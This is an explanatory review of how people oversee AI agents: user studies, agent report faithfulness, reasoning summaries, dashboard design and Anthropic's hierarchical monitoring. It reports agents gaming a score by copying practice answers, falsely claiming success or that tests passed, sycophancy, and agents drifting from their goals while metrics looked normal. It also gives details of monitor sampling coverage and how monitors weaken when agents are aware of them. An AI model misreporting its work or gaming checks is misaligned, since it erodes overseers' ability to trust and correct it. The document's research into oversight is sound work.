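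| How far participants got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects with less targeted methods. The biggest loss comes at the second step, where in 23 cases people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work.

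One task shows why this rarely helps. The agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Suppose a reviewer tries a few inputs:

| Input | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| A charge of $40 that the gym cancelled | $0 | $0 |
| A charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The first two tests would tell the reviewer nothing about the defect, although the second is a sensible test because the requirements mention cancelled charges. As with the dates of birth in the database example, a check is useful only if a wrong answer would fail it.

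This was also the easiest defect, and participants fixed it 75% of the time. The hardest, which only one person in 12 fixed, was in a function that combined overlapping classes in the same room. The function also wrongly combined back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

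Feedback may help too. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done in a fuller test. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, overseers of reliable systems may be less careful, because they see long runs of correct work. Four of the six functions in the experiment were defective, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than most overseers do.

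### Looking up a fact and noticing an error

Some new trace displays have produced much better results, mainly in tests where people knew what they were looking for.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their own interface with the standard dashboard for the same agent. Their interface separates reasoning, tool use, files and timing into different views. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With the new interface they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023), and got 93% right instead of 80%. Both interfaces offered the same kinds of information, so this is decent evidence that layout can speed up a search.

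The study's quiz told people what to find and gave them guidance on where to find it, so the results are not evidence about whether overseers would notice on their own that something is wrong. In one run, an agent had to write instructions that would help a language model answer medical questions. It broke the rules by copying the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, and scored 100% in practice but 42% on the real test. Someone asked for the test score could find it in seconds, but an overseer with no question to answer would have to wonder why the two scores were so far apart.

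*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tests something closer to oversight. Its interface, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's actions as a flow diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, some of which asked them to locate an error or explain its cause. With the diagram, they got 95% right, compared with 76% with the ordinary log, and took less than half as long. But people who are asked about the cause of an error already know there is one. VibeTrace also marks an action red only if the software registers a failure, such as a website refusing a request, so it would not mark a guessed ticket price.

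In *AgentStepper* (2026), 12 computer science students, half of them doctoral candidates, examined runs of coding agents with either a debugging tool or the usual log files. The tool barely affected their general understanding of a run, with median scores of 67% with the tool and 64% with the logs. When they knew a run had failed and had to find the bug behind it, they succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 with the logs. *AgentStepper* reports this difference as statistically significant, but on each of the two bugs, three of five people succeeded with the tool and one of six with the logs. For each bug, a difference at least that large in the tool's favour would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

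How the tool helped with one of those bugs is more persuasive than the numbers. The agent tried to change some code and got a message saying it had succeeded, but the code stayed the same. This was very hard to see in the logs. The tool showed the actual changes to the code after every step, so people could see that there were none. The same approach would have caught the failed pizza order. The participant read that the agent had added three items, but a picture of the basket beside that line would have shown two.

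### What developers read and skip

In experiments, researchers give people a trace and a reason to read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one used agents several times a week.

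They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. A few relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They spent much more effort on reviewing finished work, but even then many read something shorter than the work itself:

| What they read | What they took it to show | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | What the agent did | The agent can depart from a good plan, or carry out one step badly |
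| Test results | That the code is correct | Silent defects pass the tests |
| File names, function headings and the agent's summary of its changes | That nothing important is missing or out of place | An error can be in a line they skipped |
| A second agent's answer | That the first agent is right about an unfamiliar subject | Both agents can make the same mistake |

One developer looked only at the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong in it, and said of the agent's later steps, "I don't care what it does in between." The same habit made flowcharts risky in the Magentic-UI study. Another developer argued that people who took full responsibility for the tests could ignore the code. That is true if the tests cover everything that matters, but the tests in *Looks Fine to Me* did not, and participants were highly confident most of the times they missed a mistake.

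One developer, rather than skimming, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Several developers were happy to let an agent work freely on prototypes. A careful reviewer also has to reread all the code after an agent fixes a problem, because the fix may have changed other parts of it.

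Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They can be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but the interviews didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, partly so that the results would be easy to check. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that run for hours or even days. Someone who only glances at the plan sees much less of what such an agent does.

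Many of the developers worked hard on the plan before the agent started, which suggests a better use for the plan. Users could write their requirements in it, such as "use the official price for each person", and check the result against them afterwards. The requirements would not depend on the agent's account of its own work, but the ticks beside them would still depend on it unless a person or other software checked them against the website. Assumptions are harder to handle this way, because few people would think to mention where the family lives until they saw the box on the aquarium's website.

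## What does an agent's own report leave out?

Many people who oversee agents start with the message the agent writes when it finishes. The agent chooses what to mention each time, so if it doesn't mention backups, the reviewer can't tell whether it made one and may not think to ask. An agent whose training rewarded apparent success might also steer the reviewer toward approval. With a status page, the designer decides in advance which facts to include, and ordinary software fills them in the same way after every run. If the page has a line for backups, the reviewer sees "Backup: none" whenever there is none.

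### How much of the log reaches the report?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of their work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between real developers and coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. Two measures describe what the reports leave out:

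- omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to
- recoverability, a score for how well a reader who has only the report can list the types of action in the log (the reader was a language model)

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in how a shop calculates delivery dates. It plans to find the bug, fix it and run the tests. This invented log shows what it does:

| Step | Action | Type |
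|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | Read |
| 2 | Reads the date code | Read |
| 3 | Runs the tests, and two fail | Run |
| 4 | Deletes a folder of test data that has no backup | Run |
| 5 | Reads a test file | Read |
| 6 | Corrects the date code | Edit |
| 7 | Reads the checkout code | Read |
| 8 | Changes the checkout code to match | Edit |
| 9 | Updates the documentation | Edit |
| 10 | Rereads the date code | Read |

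The agent then reports, "I fixed the date calculation and ran the tests." Its two claims match steps 6 and 3, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

A reader would infer one edit and one command. Both are in the log, but the log has ten actions. The recoverability score is

2 × correct guesses / (actions guessed + actions in the log) = 2 × 2 / (2 + 10) ≈ 33%.

In the real sessions, agents' reports omitted an average of 90.6% of their actions. Average recoverability was 20% of the log.

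The omission figure is partly a result of the method, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. "I updated all 30 pages" would count as a reference to one action, although the reader learns about 30.

According to the abstract, neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But in the detailed results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper compares recoverability only with how far the agent had departed from its plan, and finds no relationship. The difference in omission is far too small to serve as a warning. Because nearly all reports are thin, a reviewer can't infer from a thin report that a session went badly.

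### A good summary leaves most things out

The shop's reviewer doesn't need to know that the agent read the checkout code, so a high omission rate is not a fault in itself. She does need to know about actions that failed, weren't planned or can't be undone. For example, the agent could instead have written, "I fixed the date calculation but haven't run the tests since. I also deleted a folder of test data that had no backup."

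This report also refers to two of the ten actions, and a reader would again infer one edit and one command. It therefore gets the same scores as the first report, 80% and 33%. But the reviewer now knows to run the tests and find out whether anyone needs the data.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't show how often agents leave out actions like these. They counted 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, but don't report how many of them the agents mentioned. These commands were only 0.3% of all actions, so the overall omission rate would be about the same whether agents mentioned all of them or none. The paper doesn't give separate rates for failed or unplanned actions either.

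Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, come closer to answering the question. They had agents work on 37 real software problems in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risks. A language model then wrote questions about what had happened, including failures, decisions and risks. Another reader, also a language model, answered 4,799 of these questions from different records:

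| What the reader saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly. They could have supplied nearly all the missing facts, but a reviewer would have had to know what to ask. In one session, an agent working on the web framework Django found that, with certain settings, a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. It did not explain this in its reports.

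Many of the missing facts seem to have been important. Two language models independently judged which questions in a sample of 200 concerned something a supervisor would need. On the 125 questions that both marked as relevant, the reader scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record. The gap was still 35 points at the end of the 30 sessions in which the fix worked.

The questions came from the full record, which favours a reader who has it. Language models also read the material and judged what was relevant. The results therefore don't show that a human supervisor would have made different decisions with the missing facts.

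Agents often mentioned an event but gave too little detail to be useful. One human annotator attributed 55% of the gap to this and 42% to events the agent hadn't mentioned at all, while a second attributed 59% and 34%. Adding a bare mention to a report did not improve the reader's answers, but adding the evidence raised the score by 19 points compared with the mention alone. For the date fix, a bare mention would be "There were some test issues", whereas a reviewer who read "Two tests failed before the fix, and I haven't rerun them" would know to rerun the tests.

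Telling agents what to cover may improve their reports, but mostly by making them longer. When Xu and colleagues added a general summary to existing reports, the score barely changed, from 51.2% to 51.8%. Adding a summary that had to cover the kinds of fact reports usually lack raised it to 68.6%, but that summary was more than three times as long. At equal lengths, the specific instructions raised the score by at most 2.5 points. Rewriting whole reports using the full record raised it by about eight points without making them longer, so agents could use the space better than they do.

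### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent can also describe what it meant to do instead of what it did. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turn the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then calculate

drift = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log,

where the steps have to occur in the same order.

In the first report on the date fix, the sequence is "edit, run". The plan, "read, edit, run", contains both steps in order, so the first share is 100%. In the log, the agent ran nothing after its first edit, so only one of the two steps fits and the second share is 50%. The drift is 0.5. Both of the agent's claims are true, but a reader would probably think the corrected code had passed the tests.

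In 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the report was closer to the plan than to the log. The median drift was zero, and drift increased as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55).

Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't share more with the plan than with the log, and drift can't be positive. The action types are also very broad. If the agent had deleted the folder last, the deletion would have counted as the "run" after the edit, and the drift would have been zero. The finding is a good reason to compare the report with the log when an agent has departed from its plan, but weak evidence about how often reports mislead.

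### False and unsupported claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported a claim when text matching couldn't settle it. They then checked the model against a human coder on a sample of 99 claims. The model found support for 67% of them and the human for 36%. The two agreed on 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 45%. Because the model failed this check, they drew no conclusion about how many claims were false. In one session, the agent claimed "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them.

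Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, later had people check 435 reports from the same collection against the records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may be true, but a reviewer who relies on it is guessing.

To see what agents get wrong, the researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Some belong to more than one category:

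| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | "Done", after the agent passed 225 tests but uploaded the work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13% | "All clean", based on one line of output showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check was for the previous version |

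These proportions cover only problems that users noticed, so mistakes that are harder to spot may be more common than the table shows. Fixing these problems took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and real tests had passed, so signs of effort would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have had to check whether the evidence applied to the right version and the right conditions. One agent tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with simulated services and reported that it should "start normally", but the plugin hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have described the limited test and said it had not yet checked startup with the real services.

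A detector that compares reports with the agent's records found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A language model asked only to look for such claims found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The comparison may overstate the detector's advantage if the detector and the human annotations share mistakes.

Penalising agents only for false claims could make their reports less useful, because an agent can avoid false claims by leaving things out. "I fixed the date calculation" is safer for the agent than "I fixed the date calculation and ran the tests", but it gives the reviewer even less reason to ask about the tests. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a scoring system can distinguish accurate reports both from those that are too vague and from those that overstate.

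### Claims of success after failure

Most readers first want to know whether the task succeeded. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer, using 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 tasks. It claimed success in 64 of those failures, and in 61 of the 64 it acknowledged no obstacle. Of the other seven failed runs, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent could have declared failure at any point, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

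| Result | Runs | Claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 290 | 267 (92%) |
| Failed | 71 | 64 (90%) |

The agent claimed success almost equally often whether it had succeeded or failed, so the claim is nearly worthless as evidence. A reviewer who knows the agent's record should put the chance of success at 80.3% before reading the claim and 80.7% after. In the same system, a separate check before the work began was more informative. It rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

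The agent's reasoning during failed runs often contained signs of trouble. In one run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that the task was complete. Phrases that signalled a problem or a change of approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, partly because failed runs were longer. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone. Their results come from one system and one benchmark, but other experiments have also found false claims of success.

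*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, so a company could reduce the problem considerably by choosing a different model.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes agents working on deliberately altered websites. Four of the six text-based agents signalled completion in at least 99% of runs, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Two Claude models signalled completion in only about 65% of runs, and more than half of those runs had also failed. In one task, an agent tried to return a purchase, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order. The alterations made the tasks unusually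 hard, so failures would be rarer in ordinary use. But the forged message shows that an agent can pass on a false claim of success from another source.

### Summaries of the model's reasoning

Since the reasoning can contain doubts that the final report lacks, an overseer might want to read it. But three leading developers give the companies that build on their models a summary at most, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*:

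| Developer | Most that customers can see | What they see unless they change the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary by a different model | On newer models, no reasoning text |
| OpenAI | A summary | No reasoning text |
| Google | A summary | No reasoning text |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic now says it summarises reasoning partly to prevent misuse, and that the main benefit of leaving out the summary as well is faster responses. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it said it hid the raw reasoning for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning, as quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

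OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A developer can monitor the raw reasoning, but a customer's overseer has to rely on the summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries are much shorter than the reasoning and can present a tentative recollection as fact.

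Even a model's raw reasoning can be incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to models whose reasoning anyone can read. When a model's reasoning acknowledged that a hint had influenced it, the answer shown to the user left this out 55.4% of the time, and over 90% of the time for some models. In 11.8% of cases, even the reasoning did not acknowledge the influence.

A doubt in a reasoning summary is therefore worth following up, but a summary without doubts is not good evidence that the run went well. For the date fix, whatever the agent wrote, the reviewer can see from the log that no tests ran after the edits, because the last test run comes before the first edit.

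## What should a monitoring dashboard show?

A dashboard is a screen that an overseer can glance at to see whether a system needs attention. Even a line filled in by ordinary software can mislead if it measures something other than what the reader thinks. A light in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania misled operators in this way in 1979.

### A light that showed a command

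Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the official inquiry, concluded that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse. The control room had a light for the valve, which was installed after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the Commission found that the light showed "only that the signal had been sent" to close it.

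Operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak by closing another valve, according to a btw.media article. During that time, a hot drain pipe, a filling sump, falling pressure and rising radiation around the reactor were all signs of a leak. But no instrument combined these signs to show how much water was left, and the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The commission found that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had kept it on.

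A better light might not have been enough. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on the lessons of earlier accidents. Seconds into the accident, one operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights that correctly showed that two valves were closed, which kept the pumps' water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

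### What does a green light measure?

A line on a dashboard can show an instruction, a proxy or a state. "Close signal sent" shows an instruction to a valve. "Pumps running" is a proxy for water reaching the steam generators, because the two usually go together. The valve's position is a state.

If a valve closes 999 of every 1,000 times it is told to, a light that shows only the command will be correct 99.9% of the time, but it will never reveal a stuck valve. Similarly, an overseer who flags nothing is usually right when problems are rare, but misses every problem.

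Someone designing a dashboard for the database agent would face the same choice:

| Question | Instruction | Proxy | State, or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backup? | "Backup requested" | "Backup file created" | "Test restore recovered all 300 deleted accounts" |
| Has the agent stopped? | "Stop signal sent" | "No log entries for 60 seconds" | "Process ended, database access withdrawn" |
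| Is the monitor working? | "Monitor switched on" | "No alarms today" | "Monitor caught the 9 a.m. test case" |

Designers often display instructions because the software already has a record of the commands it has sent. Checking a state takes a sensor or a test, which costs money and can fail. A designer who can't check the state can at least label the line accurately, for example as "Stop signal sent", so that the overseer knows she still has to find out whether the agent stopped.

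From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological risks did not run on conversations with people its vendors had hired to give feedback. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anyone counting flags would have seen none, just as if all the conversations had been harmless. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

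Another commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, recommends regularly testing a filter with examples it should catch. If one gets through, overseers know the filter has failed without waiting for a real case.

### From purpose to components

A dashboard could report every valve correctly and still not tell an operator whether the reactor was losing water. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technicians find faults, argued that people need to think about a system at several levels. His 1985 paper *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* describes five, which together form an abstraction hierarchy:

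| Level | Power plant | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce electricity safely | One correct record for each customer |
| Abstract function, such as what must balance | Water and energy in, out and stored | People in the database before and after |
| General function | Cooling, pressure control | Matching, merging, deleting |
| Physical function | The relief valve and what it can do | The matching rule and the database software |
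| Physical form | Where the valve is and what it looks like | Individual records and their fields |

Rasmussen wrote about physical systems, so the examples for the agent are an adaptation. Each level is the reason for the level below it and depends on that lower level to work. An overseer who asks why the agent is comparing addresses moves up to merging duplicates, and then to having one record for each customer. If she asks how the agent merges duplicates, she moves down to the matching rule.

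Moving down the hierarchy is different from zooming in on a chart. A dashboard could show the number of log entries by week, day or minute, and all three counts would belong at the bottom of the table.

The level of balances is especially useful for catching faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose the database held 10,000 records before the run, and the agent merged 1,200 pairs and deleted 300 dormant accounts. That leaves 8,500 records, so the record count looks fine. But suppose software also counts people, treating each combination of surname, address and date of birth as one person, and it found 8,860 people before the run. Deleting the 300 accounts should leave 8,560 people, but there are only 8,500 records, so 60 people have disappeared.

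The designer did not have to predict that the agent would merge husbands with wives, because any error that loses people would upset the balance, just as a leak anywhere in a cooling system would. Mistyped dates of birth in some records would also make the count slightly wrong, so an overseer would have to learn how large a gap is normal.

Kim Vicente and Rasmussen later developed this idea into a method for designing displays, called ecological interface design. William Pawlak and Vicente tested it in *Inducing effective operator control through ecological interface design* (1996), in which people ran a simulated plant that supplied heated water. One display showed the equipment, and another added higher-level functions such as the balances of water and energy. People performed similarly with both displays in normal conditions. When something broke, those with the fuller display noticed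 sooner and diagnosed the fault more accurately. But the fuller display also gave them more information, so the experiment does not show that the hierarchy itself made the difference.

When a balance fails, the overseer has to find out why. A drill-down, a link from a summary to the evidence beneath it, can lead her to the cause. The summary "60 people missing" could link to the merges in which dates of birth differ, and each merge could link to its entry in the log. If the summary linked straight to all 1,500 log entries, she would have to search them herself.

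### More detail for people who control drones

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They found promising evidence that it helps people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents to understand the situation and perform better, without adding to their mental workload. They did not reach the same conclusion about people who only monitor agents, whose role is closer to watching a dashboard. Results also varied with the task and with how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

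In an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016), people used an agent's help to send unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, the agent recommended a plan and a second choice, and its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants saw the plans alone, with the agent's reasons, or with both its reasons and its predictions, including how uncertain those predictions were. They performed better with more detail, and their response times and workload did not increase.

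This is a better result than in the hiring experiment, where an AI's reasoning led people to use less of the information only they had. This may be because the vehicle operators had two plans to compare, so the reasons helped them choose. With a single recommendation, reasons may mostly serve as an argument for accepting it.

Adding more detail can undo the benefit of showing overseers an agent's reasons. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. When people knew little about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. They became complacent again when the researchers added information that was hard to interpret.

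The operators in these experiments could look at every plan. Someone responsible for thousands of agent sessions can't do that, however well designed the display is, so software has to summarise the sessions first.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The company expected some kinds of misuse, such as spam, but not all of them. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how it watches for both. The system works in four steps:

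1. A language model summarises each interaction. A request and its response can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and include screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down what the user does, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
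3. The model also assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples that the team has written. It has instructions to flag anything plainly harmful even if it fits none of them.
4. A person reads the usage summaries that the tiers pick out. If she agrees that one looks like a violation, she checks the interactions it cites and a random selection of others before the company warns or bans the user.

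The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the written definitions did not cover. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the conversations, because they can contain the same private information.

The more common approach is to have a classifier give each interaction a score for harm. That works badly for click farms, which defraud advertisers by clicking on their adverts over and over. Here is an invented comparison:

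| | Software tester | Click farm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Typical request | "Click the blue button" | "Click the blue button" |
| Harm score for each request | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Requests scored above 0.5 | None | None |
| Usage summary | Tests the checkout page of one shop | Clicks on adverts on 400 unrelated websites |

Lowering the threshold would flag the tester along with the click farm. Adding up or averaging the scores wouldn't tell them apart either, because the two accounts have identical scores. The harm is in the pattern across requests, and scoring each request separately leaves out the facts that reveal it.

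A summary can also discard the details that reveal a pattern. If the interaction summaries recorded only "clicked a button", the usage summary could not mention 400 websites. In Blackwell's terms, the usage summary is a garbling of the interaction summaries, which are a garbling of the conversations. The people who write the instructions for the interaction summaries therefore have to decide what to keep before anyone knows which pattern will matter.

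### What the ratings measured

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the interaction summaries by comparing a sample of them with the original conversations, some of which came from colleagues who were deliberately testing the system. They answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate, meaning it had no invented content, and whether it was complete, meaning it included everything important. On accuracy, 96% of the summaries got "Mostly" or better, and on completeness 98% did.

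These are good results, but they allow for minor faults and are averages over many kinds of interaction. In an account with 300 interactions, a 2% failure rate would mean about six summaries that leave out something important. Those omissions would hardly matter when detecting a click farm, because the other 294 summaries would show the pattern. But if someone asks about explosives once, a single bad summary could hide that request, and the average rating doesn't show how often summaries fail on such requests.

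The usage summaries are harder to check because their conclusions are broader. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable indicators" of how people use the system, but publish no figure for this. They did compare the harm tiers with human judgments and adjusted the instructions to improve the tiers. But in the procedure they describe, the reviewer opens the original conversations only if the usage summary looks suspicious. This is a good way to catch false alarms, but if a summary made a harmful account look innocent, the reviewer would have no reason to open its conversations.

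Later research on related monitors suggests that the structure of the summaries matters. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Neil Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on agents that secretly did something harmful alongside their main task. Some monitors summarised parts of a run and then judged the summaries, others read the run in order, and a hybrid combined the two. The hybrid consistently beat the existing designs, but the monitors became much less reliable when the agent knew about the monitoring. These monitors judged single runs, so the experiment doesn't test whether usage summaries can reveal patterns across an account.

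### When the numbers looked normal

In two incidents at AI companies, overseers followed accurate numbers and missed a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task, and researchers seldom dealt with them directly. The researchers followed automated scores, summaries and the datasets that the agents produced, and the scores looked normal.

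They missed that one agent had decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this in the notebook, and other agents followed its example. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook. The blogger thezvi agrees in the review *Anthropic Risk Report* that the delay is a reason for concern.

The scores were a proxy for progress. The researchers wanted new techniques, but refining old ones probably kept the scores good. A line that measured this goal more directly, such as "New techniques tried since Monday: 0", would have shown the change. So would reading a page of the notebook each day, because the agents had written down what they were doing.

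The other incident happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases did not include a specific one for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the test results and user data were good.

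Users' approval was another proxy. It rises when a model becomes more helpful, but it can also rise when the model becomes more flattering. In this case, people had read the model's raw answers and noticed something wrong, so more reading would not have solved the problem. Their unease was not quantified and was given too little weight.

OpenAI has since said that concerns of this kind can block a release even when the numbers look good. It is hard to tell how often blocking a release would be right, because the account doesn't include how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. An easy first step would be to ask the testers for a few of the answers that bothered them and then test for whatever those answers had in common. A dashboard could show unresolved concerns beside the scores, with links to the examples.

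### Reading records at random

Nobody thought to add a dashboard line for new techniques or sycophancy until something had gone wrong. Overseers can look for problems that a dashboard doesn't track by reading a random sample of the raw records. Because the sample is random, neither the agent nor the software that writes the summaries can influence which records the overseer sees.

If a problem affects a share *p* of records, the chance that one random record is free of it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* records are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

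1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a problem that affects 1% of records, reading 300 gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For other frequencies, the figures are:

| Share of records with the problem | Chance that 300 records include a case | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

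If a fraction *p* of items are wrong, a reviewer needs to check roughly 3 divided by *p* of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. In the database example, 5% of the merges were wrong, so a reviewer who compared 59 random merges with the original records would have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

The same calculation applies to a clean sample. If a sample of 300 records contains no problems, the overseer can be 95% confident that problems affect less than about 1% of all records. In a system with 10,000 sessions a day, that could still mean nearly 100 bad sessions a day.

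The overseer also has to recognise the problem when she sees it. In the last Magentic-UI study, reviewers with the ordinary trace caught 54% of wrong answers. At that rate, she would need to read about 550 records instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing a problem that affects 1% of records.

Reviewers can also use sampling to check summaries. Reading each sampled record next to its summary shows them how often the summaries leave out something important in ordinary use. The sample has to include accounts that look harmless.

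### When problems are rare or spread out

Reading a random sample of sessions is a poor way to find rare events. If a monitor flags 109 of 10,000 sessions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, one harmful session remains among the 9,891 unflagged ones. Someone who reads 300 of those at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

Software can read far more than people can, but companies may sample its input too. rud.is gives the rates for one of the automated monitors that Anthropic runs on its own staff's use of Claude, as of summer 2026. If a certain kind of misbehaviour occurs several times, independently, these rates imply the following:

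| Traffic | Share monitored | Chance of checking at least one of 10 cases | Cases before a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with significant effects by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | About 15,000 |

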